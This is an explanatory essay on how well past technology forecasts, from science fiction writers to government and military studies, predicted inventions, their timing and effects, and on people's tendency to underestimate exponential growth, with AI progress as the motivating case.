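# How fast people expect AI to advance and spread, and what the record of technology forecasting shows

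## What a technology forecast can be about

Technology forecasting means predicting which devices and methods will exist, how well they will work, how many people will use them and what will change as a result. Governments, companies and science fiction writers have all tried it. Much of the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is over forecasts of how capable the systems will become, how soon most people and firms will rely on them, and how that will affect work.

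An old and popular belief about technology forecasts is that people foresee single inventions fairly well but misjudge what inventions do in combination, how progress speeds up, and how long a new technology takes to spread. Its best-known form comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who wrote in 1953 that it is "easy to predict an automobile in 1880" but "very hard to predict a traffic problem". Garson O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, gives that as the original wording. It appeared in the essay "Social Science Fiction", which NESFA, a science fiction society, lists among the contents of Reginald Bretnor's collection *Modern Science Fiction*. A snappier version about predicting the traffic jam is often attributed to another writer, Frederik Pohl, but in 1968 Pohl credited it to an unnamed "somebody", apparently Asimov,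 according to The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile*.

Robert Heinlein, a contemporary of Asimov's, made the same complaint about a different effect. In the essay "Pandora's Box", he wrote that plenty of people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but no writer he knew of had foreseen what the car would do to American courtship and sex. Heinlein drafted the essay in 1949–50, *Galaxy* magazine printed it in 1952 as "Where to?", and he later expanded it for a book. The Heinlein Archives' *Pandora's Box* page dates the book to 1965, while O'Toole dates it to 1966. The passage on courtship almost certainly belongs to the expansion, since Heinlein treats the contraceptive pill as already available and American regulators did not approve it until 1960.

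So both men were looking back. Neither produced a forecast from 1880 that anyone could check.

A third version adds a middle step that Asimov's and Heinlein's sentences lack. The editor Gardner Dozois wrote in 1972 that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but fiction that foresees what the drive-in did to teenage sexual behaviour is "vanishingly rare". O'Toole shows that the novelist Cory Doctorow later retold this as advice to notice the car and the cinema and work out the drive-in from the two. That middle step is a recombination, a new thing made by joining existing ones.

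### Five things to be right or wrong about

"Predicting the automobile" could mean at least five different things, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on the next.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether an invention is possible, where an invention is a device or method that someone has shown to work at least once. Asimov's "easy" seems fair for this kind of forecast, since steam carriages had run on roads for decades by 1880 and Nikolaus Otto had built a four-stroke engine in 1876. It is harder to forecast when an invention will arrive. Carl Benz patented a petrol car in 1886, so a forecaster who had named 1900 would have been right that the car was possible but would have dated it fourteen years too late.

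A forecast can also be about capability, meaning what a technology can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. For a car, that means speed, range, load and reliability. Capability can be a poor guide to what people experience in everyday use. A 1969 survey of transport, which the Federal Highway Administration revisited decades later, began from the fact that cars could go 100 miles an hour or more but averaged closer to 10 on clogged city streets.

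A forecast can also be about how widely people will use a technology, which is a separate question. Adoption is a person or firm starting to use a technology; diffusion is the spread of adoption, and of depth of use, through a population over time. Science fiction writers often skip this stage. Gary Westfahl, in the magazine Locus, described two common mistakes, which are assuming that an expensive device will become cheap enough for almost everybody and assuming that people drop the old method as soon as a better one exists. In Hugo Gernsback's novel *Ralph 124C 41+*, a thought-recording machine is said to have entirely replaced pen and pencil, even though the hero signs an autograph earlier in the book. A forecaster who expected horses to leave the streets as soon as cars worked would have made the second mistake.

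Finally, a forecast can be about effects, the changes in work, output or social life that follow from a technology's use, such as traffic jams. According to the science fiction site Reactor (2026), traffic jams were a hazard for drivers by November 1921, about 35 years after Benz's patent.

Part of the gap between "easy" and "very hard" comes from multiplying probabilities. To forecast the traffic jam, a writer in 1880 had to be right that the car was possible, that it would become cheap and reliable enough, that a great many people would buy one, and that the roads would not keep pace. If the writer had an 80% chance of being right at each step, provided the earlier ones came true, the chance of getting all four right was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Forecasts of effects should therefore be right less often than forecasts of inventions in any fair count, even if forecasters have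 no particular difficulty predicting social change.

It is less clear than the car remarks suggest that they also have such a blindness. In *Anticipations* (1901), written when few people had ridden in a car, H. G. Wells expected faster transport to spread cities far into the countryside. A character in Booth Tarkington's novel *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1918), in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Automobile Quotes*, warns that cars will change life more than most people expect and will alter war, but much of this had already happened by the time the novel was published.

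Heinlein's 1952 list of forecasts is awkward for his argument. According to Gizmodo, it included the claim that contraception and the control of disease were changing relations between the sexes enough to remake society. That forecast of an effect was somewhat overstated but has proved largely right. He also predicted that within fifteen years a technical breakthrough would make every existing house obsolete. *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (Wright, 2007) quotes a 1966 postscript in which he admitted to having fallen "flat on my face" with that forecast.

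Broader verdicts conflict too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* entry gives the genre's political and social predictions a slightly higher success rate than its technical ones, but offers no count. The forum essay *Futurism's Track Record* is closer to Asimov's view. It says past futurists predicted well what was feasible, tended to expect it too early, and were poor at foreseeing social consequences or which working devices would sell. Both verdicts are also impressions from wide reading. A reader's comment under the essay gives airships as an example. Writers spent generations imagining how airships would capture cities and sink navies, and nearly all were wrong, because the outcome depended on details such as frame strength and wind drag. Counts are scarce, but Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports one in which Asimov, Heinlein and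 Arthur C. Clarke all scored better on pure technology than on their forecasts overall.

### Linear, exponential and accelerating growth

Forecasts of capability and use usually concern a quantity that changes over time, and three patterns of change are easy to confuse. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. Acceleration means that the percentage rises, so the doubling time shortens. In the example below, all three start at 100 and reach 200 after one period.

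| Pattern | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | falls from 100% to 20% |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 100% throughout |
| Accelerating | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,250 | 21,000 | rises from 100% to 300% |

**Steady exponential growth is not acceleration.** The growth rate in the exponential row is constant, even though the amounts added keep getting bigger (100, 200, 400 and so on), which people would ordinarily call speeding up. A quantity that grows by a share *g* each period doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) periods. This doubling time is always one period in the exponential row, but it shrinks from one period to half of one in the accelerating row. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line and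 acceleration bends upwards.

The distinction helps explain why a forecast was wrong. Someone who saw the first step and kept adding 100 would expect 600 after five periods. If the true figure was 3,200, the forecast was too low by a factor of about five, even though growth had not accelerated. The forecaster had treated constant percentage growth as a straight line. Someone who expected steady doubling would also miss badly if growth followed the accelerating row, but because the growth rate changed.

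Forecasters can also expect acceleration that never comes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that better technology helps people develop new technology faster, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. The blogger Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, thinks this idea caused many of Kurzweil's forecasts to fail. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and says growth had been roughly linear since 1950. Adoption is also limited because no more than 100% of a population can take something up, so it tends to follow an S-curve that starts slowly, steepens and then flattens.

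### How to grade a forecast

The simplest grade is the hit rate, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number that could be judged right or wrong. The result depends heavily on the judge. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of the futurist Kurzweil, gave him 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as nearly correct. Luu went through the list Diamandis had cited and got 7%.

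A forecaster's hit rate depends partly on how graders treat unclear cases. Karnofsky reports that Asimov made 11 correct technology forecasts, 4 incorrect ones and 8 that were ambiguous or near misses. His hit rate is 73% if those eight are left out and 48% if they count as failures. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model repeat part of that grading on a single newspaper article by Asimov. Of the ten forecasts that both the model and the human graders picked out, they gave the same score to seven.

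Forecasters can also get a high hit rate by answering easy questions. Luke Muehlhauser, reviewing long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. The remedy is to check whether the forecaster was more accurate than a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken on the date of the forecast or a straight-line projection of the past trend. Few old forecasts come with a baseline, so the graders in Karnofsky's count instead used a five-point scale of difficulty, from "already generally known" to "prescient, no trend to go off".

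The useful grade for a dated forecast is its timing error, the forecast date minus the actual date, with its sign. A forecast of 1990 for something that arrived in 2000 scores minus ten, meaning it was ten years too early. The sign distinguishes a group that is imprecise, with half its errors at minus ten and half at plus ten, from one with a bias that could be corrected for, with every error at minus ten. If something never arrives, the error has no final value. Heinlein's housing breakthrough, due by 1965, had still not come in 1980, so the error was at least fifteen years and growing. Dropping such cases makes forecasters look less over-eager than they were. By Luu's account, Kurzweil's date for unbounded life expectancy slid from 2011 in a 2001 essay to 2029 in a 2016 essay, a slip of 18 years in 15.

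Forecasts can be graded most informatively when they give a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. With many such forecasts, one can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Most historical forecasters gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be graded in these ways. As Muehlhauser points out, getting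 half of one's predictions right is respectable at 50% confidence and poor at 90%.

None of these methods works on a vague forecast. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check (it was about 6.1 billion), with a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Heinlein's "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door" is also vague. Wright, answering a critic who had found Heinlein's list of predictions laughably inaccurate, gave this one a B, reasoning that robot probes do visit the planets and that the opposite prediction would now look absurd.

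Lists of famous blunders are no better as evidence. Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. The remark is still quoted, but we can't tell from it how many astronomers of the time would have agreed. Muehlhauser found that most writing on long-range forecasting relies on lists like these, with believers listing prescient forecasts and doubters listing failures. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction discounts its own long list of the genre's successful predictions, estimating that there are a dozen misses or stretched cases for each one.

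### Four claims instead of one

The popular belief bundles together four claims that could fail separately.

The claim that people foresee single inventions fairly well would be doubtful if graded forecasts did no better than a baseline, or if major inventions had arrived with hardly anyone expecting them. A hit rate leaves out unexpected inventions because it counts only what somebody forecast. Science fiction writers, for example, wrote about robots but did not foresee the transistor.

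The claim about combinations is harder to test, because almost every invention joins older parts and the line between a part and a combination is a matter of judgement. It would count against the claim if forecasters had predicted combinations about as often and as accurately as they predicted parts. There are individual cases, such as the "joymaker" that Pohl described in a novel serialised in 1965–66, a portable device that served as telephone, credit card, alarm clock and reference library. For the reasons just given, one good guess is weak evidence, but many such guesses in a systematic sample would be strong evidence against the claim.

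The claim that forecasters underestimate acceleration holds only if the growth rate rose and forecasters expected a smaller increase. Underestimates of steady exponential growth do not support the claim, though people often cite them as if they did. Forecasts that landed on both sides of the result would count against it, and so would a run of forecasts that expected too much, like Kurzweil's on lifespans.

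Testing the claim about diffusion requires forecasts of what share of a population will use a technology by a given date, not just forecasts that the technology will exist. Small errors in those forecasts would refute the claim. If the errors were large but as often too early as too late, they would support only a weaker version, that people are bad at guessing how long adoption takes but do not consistently expect it too soon.

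## How well single inventions have been foreseen

Researchers who have graded large sets of old technology forecasts have mostly found that fewer than half came true on time. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

### What counts as coming true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, which is a lenient standard because even the newest predictions were about 36 years old by then. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. People who predicted no change did about as well as people who predicted change.

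*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed a famous list from 1967, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" by 2000. Eight experts independently rated each forecast, as Muehlhauser explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). They used 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for plain wrong and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. That threshold is fairly strict, since a forecast rated 2 by seven experts and 3 by the eighth would average 2.125 and fail.

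Forecasters look much better when exact dates don't matter. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A statement scored 1 if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental version in use by 2020, even if armies had bought few or none, or the technology had appeared fifteen years early. When Kott and Perconti asked only whether a statement had pointed to a promising line of research, the figure rose to 89%.

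H. G. Wells did better than those military forecasters, though by a looser standard. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in his *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right.

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, set a much harder test for about 300 forecasts. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, and only 14% of longer ones. The team later extended the work for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the larger sample as 1,055 verified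 forecasts and reports that short-term ones were again more accurate.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of that team, later used the 30% rule to check 435 forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 (37%) succeeded.

The same rule gave 14% in one study and 37% in the other, but the studies used different documents, and Open Philanthropy had picked the later set partly for its analytical rigour. The rule is also easier to meet for longer forecasts, because the window for a 30-year forecast is 18 years wide. Most of Mullins's forecasts were for more than 20 years ahead, and Fye et al. had excluded forecasts that long as outliers.

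| Graded by | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of fulfilment | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average of "good prediction that has materialised" or better | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | About 300 dated technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
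| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts of 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, or within a stated range | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, mostly for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

### Whether and when

The gap between 37% and 76% suggests that forecasters find it easier to predict whether an invention will arrive than when. Fye et al. found signs of this within a single set of forecasts. Forecasts made by asking experts most often came true eventually, while those made with quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, came closest on the date. Of the nine attributes they checked, only the forecast's method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

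Fye et al. found that forecasters overestimated how long a technology would take to arrive about as often as they underestimated it. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts, including those about population and the economy. These results are good evidence against the common assumption that technology generally arrives sooner than forecasters expect.

This evidence is incomplete because it leaves out two groups of cases that would shift the results in opposite directions. The first is forecasts of things that never arrived, which were mostly too optimistic. Mullins could calculate timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts used in the analysis. The second is inventions that nobody forecast, which arrived sooner than people expected.

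Experts were the clearest exception in Mullins's data. The events they forecast happened about six years earlier than predicted, on average. But the average covers only 19 events, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation. Some of its forecasts were strange, such as one that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. That sounds like the bazooka, which dates from 1942. A grader who takes such a forecast literally will record the event as happening decades earlier than predicted.

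### Computing was easier than hibernation

Some fields have been far more predictable than others. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

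Kott and Perconti found a similar split in military technology. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored an average of 0.87 for accuracy, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons aimed at a visible target averaged 0.50. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

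Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend. There was no such trend in hibernation. Mullins's figures fit this explanation, since 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. This is weak support, though, because the expert forecasts came almost entirely from the RAND study and covered different subjects.

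Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the split "far from obvious". In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser warns that very few studies of this kind can show which factors made forecasts accurate.

The split also fits poorly with the idea that inventions are predictable because they are single. Kahn and Wiener foresaw business computing, which joins many parts, but were wrong about human hibernation, which is about as single as an invention gets.

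### Thirteen inventions from 1937

A US government list from 1937 gives some idea of which inventions forecasters missed. It comes from *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a committee report directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. A newspaper feature of the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists the 13 inventions that the committee wanted planners to study immediately.

| Invention | What became of it |
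|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Machines picked nearly all American cotton by about 1970 |
| Air conditioning | About nine in ten American homes now have it |
| Plastics | World output rose from about 2 million tonnes in 1950 to over 400 million a year |
| Photoelectric cell | Became common in automatic doors, counters and sorting machines |
| Cotton- and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Sold well, but nylon and polyester overtook them |
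| Synthetic rubber | Became a major industry in the Second World War and now supplies about half of the world's rubber |
| Prefabricated houses | Remained a minority; builders still put up most American houses on site |
| Television | Nearly nine in ten American households had a set by 1960 |
| Facsimile transmission | Became standard in offices in the 1980s, before email displaced most of it |
| Automobile trailer | Led to mobile homes and holiday caravans, but most people kept living in ordinary houses |
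| Petrol from coal | Germany and South Africa relied on it, but it never competed with oil in the United States |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Helicopters became important for rescue, war and offshore work, but not for everyday travel |
| Tray agriculture (growing plants without soil) | Some greenhouse growers use it; most crops still grow in soil |

Seven of the 13 inventions became ordinary parts of American life or industry, if we count the fax, which took half a century. The fibres, trailers and steep-flight aircraft found narrower uses, and the other three stayed marginal in the United States. That is a respectable result, although another grader could easily classify two or three of them differently.

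The list was an easy test of foreseeing inventions, however, because all 13 already existed in some form in 1937. The committee was predicting which existing inventions would matter. It had good reason to choose from these, since 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 had taken an average of about 50 years to go from first working model or patent to important use. If later inventions moved at the same pace, most of those that would matter by the 1960s would already have had a working model or patent by 1937.

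Some of the most important inventions arrived sooner but weren't among the 13. The list leaves out the atomic bomb, radar and the computer, which Mills and Mills (2020) name as iconic inventions of the Second World War, as well as antibiotics, the jet engine and the transistor. The atomic bomb and radar were harder to foresee, because physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938 and governments were keeping their radar work secret. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine in England in April 1937. Even for a list of only 13, these are large omissions, because it was meant to prepare the country for its next great industries.

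### Effects were harder than inventions

Wise's comparison of predictions about technical changes with predictions about their effects is the most direct test of Asimov's remark. The predictions about effects were significantly less accurate, and both kinds came from the period when Americans took up the car. The result deserves a lot of weight, but "significantly" means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is necessarily large.

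Wise's result also concerns effects in general, so it doesn't show that forecasters have special trouble with combinations of inventions. One prediction might be about how electric light would change working hours, and another about how the car and the cinema together would change courtship. Both are predictions of effects, and forecasters could be equally poor at both.

Arb Research, the firm Karnofsky commissioned to grade predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, found the same pattern as Wise: the writers were right more often about what technology could do than about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Leaving out unclear cases, the three together were right on 110 of 216 predictions about technology alone (51%) and 61 of the other 173 (35%). Each writer did better on technology alone: 73% against 32% for Asimov, 51% against 40% for Clarke and 41% against 19% for Heinlein.

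Some gap is to be expected, as in the traffic jam example. If the writers had a 51% chance of being right about a technology and a 35% chance of being right about its effect, they would have been right about the effect about two times in three when the technology came. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups of predictions concern different technologies, but the writers don't seem to have been blind to social change.

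Some social outcomes are no harder to forecast than technology. In Mullins's sample, 41% of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

Ogburn's committee did well on some effects too. It asked whether the cotton picker would send surplus Southern workers into Northern and Western cities, and warned that the consequences for Black Americans might be catastrophic. Millions of Black Southerners left over the next three decades, and sharecropping collapsed, although wartime jobs drew many people north before the machines spread. The committee said air conditioning "may or may not" affect Southern cities and draw factories to warmer regions. Southern cities boomed, but that forecast would have fit any outcome.

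### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Karnofsky and Luu reached opposite conclusions about futurists' records. Karnofsky asked whether poor past records justified dismissing long-range forecasts about AI, and judged the three science fiction writers' record "fine". Luu found that every futurist in an independently chosen sample had a poor record.

Karnofsky and Luu graded very different people. Karnofsky chose writers famous for their stories and had Arb grade only their non-fiction, so that nobody was on the list for having predicted well. Across all their predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom made their names with bold claims about the future. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several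 others made predictions too vague to score.

How the graders treated unclear cases explains little of the difference. If every unclear case counts as a failure, Clarke's score falls to 40%, Asimov's to 35% and Heinlein's to 28%, still far above those of Luu's futurists. Strictness about what counts as correct could explain much more, as the large gap between Diamandis's and Luu's scores for Kurzweil suggests. Karnofsky cites two other gradings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and their results fall between those two scores. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

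Scoring is only part of the explanation, because Arb's graders also found very large differences between forecasters. On predictions they rated difficult, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Heinlein's 6% is within the range of Luu's futurists. Asimov correctly forecast in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

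So the results depend heavily on the choice of forecasters, and neither sample represents futurists in general. Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about particular people than their overall verdicts suggest. Karnofsky calls Heinlein's record bad and Kurzweil's too aggressive, while Luu thinks that people with deep knowledge of a field can forecast it well, and gives the software engineer Steve Yegge a score of 50%. Luu admits that choosing Yegge and the other good forecasters from memory may have biased the result. Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference is better evidence on that point.

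### Well, or only better?

Kahn and Wiener did not predict well by their own standard. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list, but only about 45% came true. Muehlhauser considered whether they had meant something weaker, but they also listed "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a more than 83% chance of coming true. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but doesn't think this makes them useless, since being right on 40–50% of interesting predictions can be valuable if nobody presents them as near-certain.

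It is harder to say whether these forecasts beat a sensible baseline, because none of the studies had one stronger than random guessing. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time once Mullins removed outliers, and the statistical test showed only that this shortfall could be chance, so Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method did better than random guessing is too strong. Muehlhauser, in the review for Open Philanthropy, didn't find the random-guess comparison convincing either.

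Muehlhauser concluded more broadly that it is difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts. Even precise ones can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

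Given those limits, the belief that people foresee single inventions "fairly well" is better supported as a relative claim than as an absolute one. Forecasters have often been right that something would exist within a few decades, especially in computing. They have been much less reliable about dates, and the best available comparisons show that they predicted effects less accurately than inventions. But these success rates leave out the inventions that came as a surprise. Kott and Perconti regard that as a profound limitation of their own study, because failing to foresee a weapon can be as serious as expecting one that never comes. To measure how often forecasters miss important inventions, someone would have to list those of a given period first and then look for earlier forecasts of each one.

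## Projecting from the present in a straight line

Old technology forecasts did best where the forecaster had a measured trend to extend. But people underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which is a common kind of trend. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to seven months for AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 16 after 28 months. Someone who saw it go from 1 to 2 and projected in a straight line, adding 1 every seven months, would expect 5.

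| Months | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Adding the first period's gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Forecast as a share of the true figure | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 31% |

Regularly updating a straight-line forecast helps less than one might hope. If a measure doubles every seven months and a forecaster redraws the line that often, using the latest gain, each forecast of the next reading will be 25% too low, an error that is easy to dismiss as noise. Each 28-month forecast will be too low by a factor of more than five.

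### Guessing the next number

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on how people project exponential growth. They showed people five yearly values of an index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

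The participants' answers didn't follow an exact straight line. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar described the typical answers with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^*b* each year, people extend it as if the factor were *α*e^(*βb*), where *α* is usually 1 or slightly more and *β* is about 0.2. In the example *b* is 1, so with *α* at 1 people multiply by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7. At that rate 148 grows to only about 400 in five years, less than the 613 they would get by adding the last year's gain five times. With graphs, *β* dropped to about 0.04, which gives about 180.

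Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same error in borrowing. US household surveys from 1977 and 1983 had asked people what it would cost in total to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. About 98% gave too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower doesn't have the full $1,000 for the whole year. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics.

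This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure of bias was a single question with no reward for accuracy. The answer also depends on what people think is a normal interest rate and takes several steps to work out.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured the bias more directly in a representative US sample. They classed about a third of people as fully biased, meaning they ignored compounding altogether. The 569 participants answered ten questions online and earned more for accurate answers. In one question, they had to work out what fixed sum would match $100 growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The right answer is $673, while someone who ignores compounding would say $300. Levy and Tasoff scored accuracy on a scale where 0 means assuming straight-line growth and 1 means answering correctly. The median was 0.53, which by their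 formula corresponds to an answer of about $375. Only 4% of people were completely correct, although everyone had a week and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

So a literal straight line describes about a third of people. Most of the others allow for some compounding, but too little.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran an experiment in late March 2020, when Covid-19 had closed Switzerland's schools and most of its shops. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, in fields outside science and engineering. About a quarter of them read that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and estimated how many it would have in 30 days. The correct answer is about 1 million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of guesses were too low. A straight-line projection gives about 8,600, so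 the median guess was far closer to that figure than to the correct answer.

### What reduces the error

Warning people about the bias sometimes reduces it. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans online to estimate US case numbers for the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In a second experiment, a three-sentence warning reduced the error. But Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still underestimated growth drastically.

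One possible explanation is that the American warning also said cases were doubling every three days. People seem to find doubling times much easier to work with than percentages. When Schonger and Sele gave students a doubling time of three days instead of a daily growth rate of 26%, the median guess rose from 15,000 to 256,000, which is still only about a quarter of the right answer.

Estimating growth in steps has had mixed results. In a third experiment, Lammers and colleagues had some of their American participants estimate cases 15 days ahead in five steps of three days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who made the estimate in a single step. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that going year by year made no difference in earlier experiments, because people applied the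 same too-small multiplier at every step. The participants in the Lammers experiment may have done better because each step was exactly one doubling.

The most effective change was to ask how long the disease would take to reach 1 million cases. When Schonger and Sele did this, the median answer was the correct 30 days, whether the students had seen a growth rate or a doubling time. Presenting a falling series instead of a rising one also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students falling series, such as one that drops from 22,026 to 403 over five readings and should reach 3 after five more. The best quarter of the students who predicted the final value got it about right. Many rising quantities can be restated as falling ones. For instance, as prices rise, the amount of petrol that a dollar buys falls.

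Ordinary graphs do little to help people predict exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a chart of how $100 would grow, and it had no effect on their answers. Logarithmic scales work better. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30. With a log scale, estimates were close to correct when daily growth averaged 31%. For the fastest outbreaks, the log scale was clearly better mainly when the ordinary chart's axis ran up to 10,000, which made the early growth look flat.

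Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people for *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022) and found that participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. This may be why log scales help, since they show exponential growth as a straight line that the viewer only has to continue.

People can underestimate growth more when they see more data. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch psychology students the same growth curve as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. This is probably because people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same curve is shown with more numbers.

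### Reading test scores on a log scale

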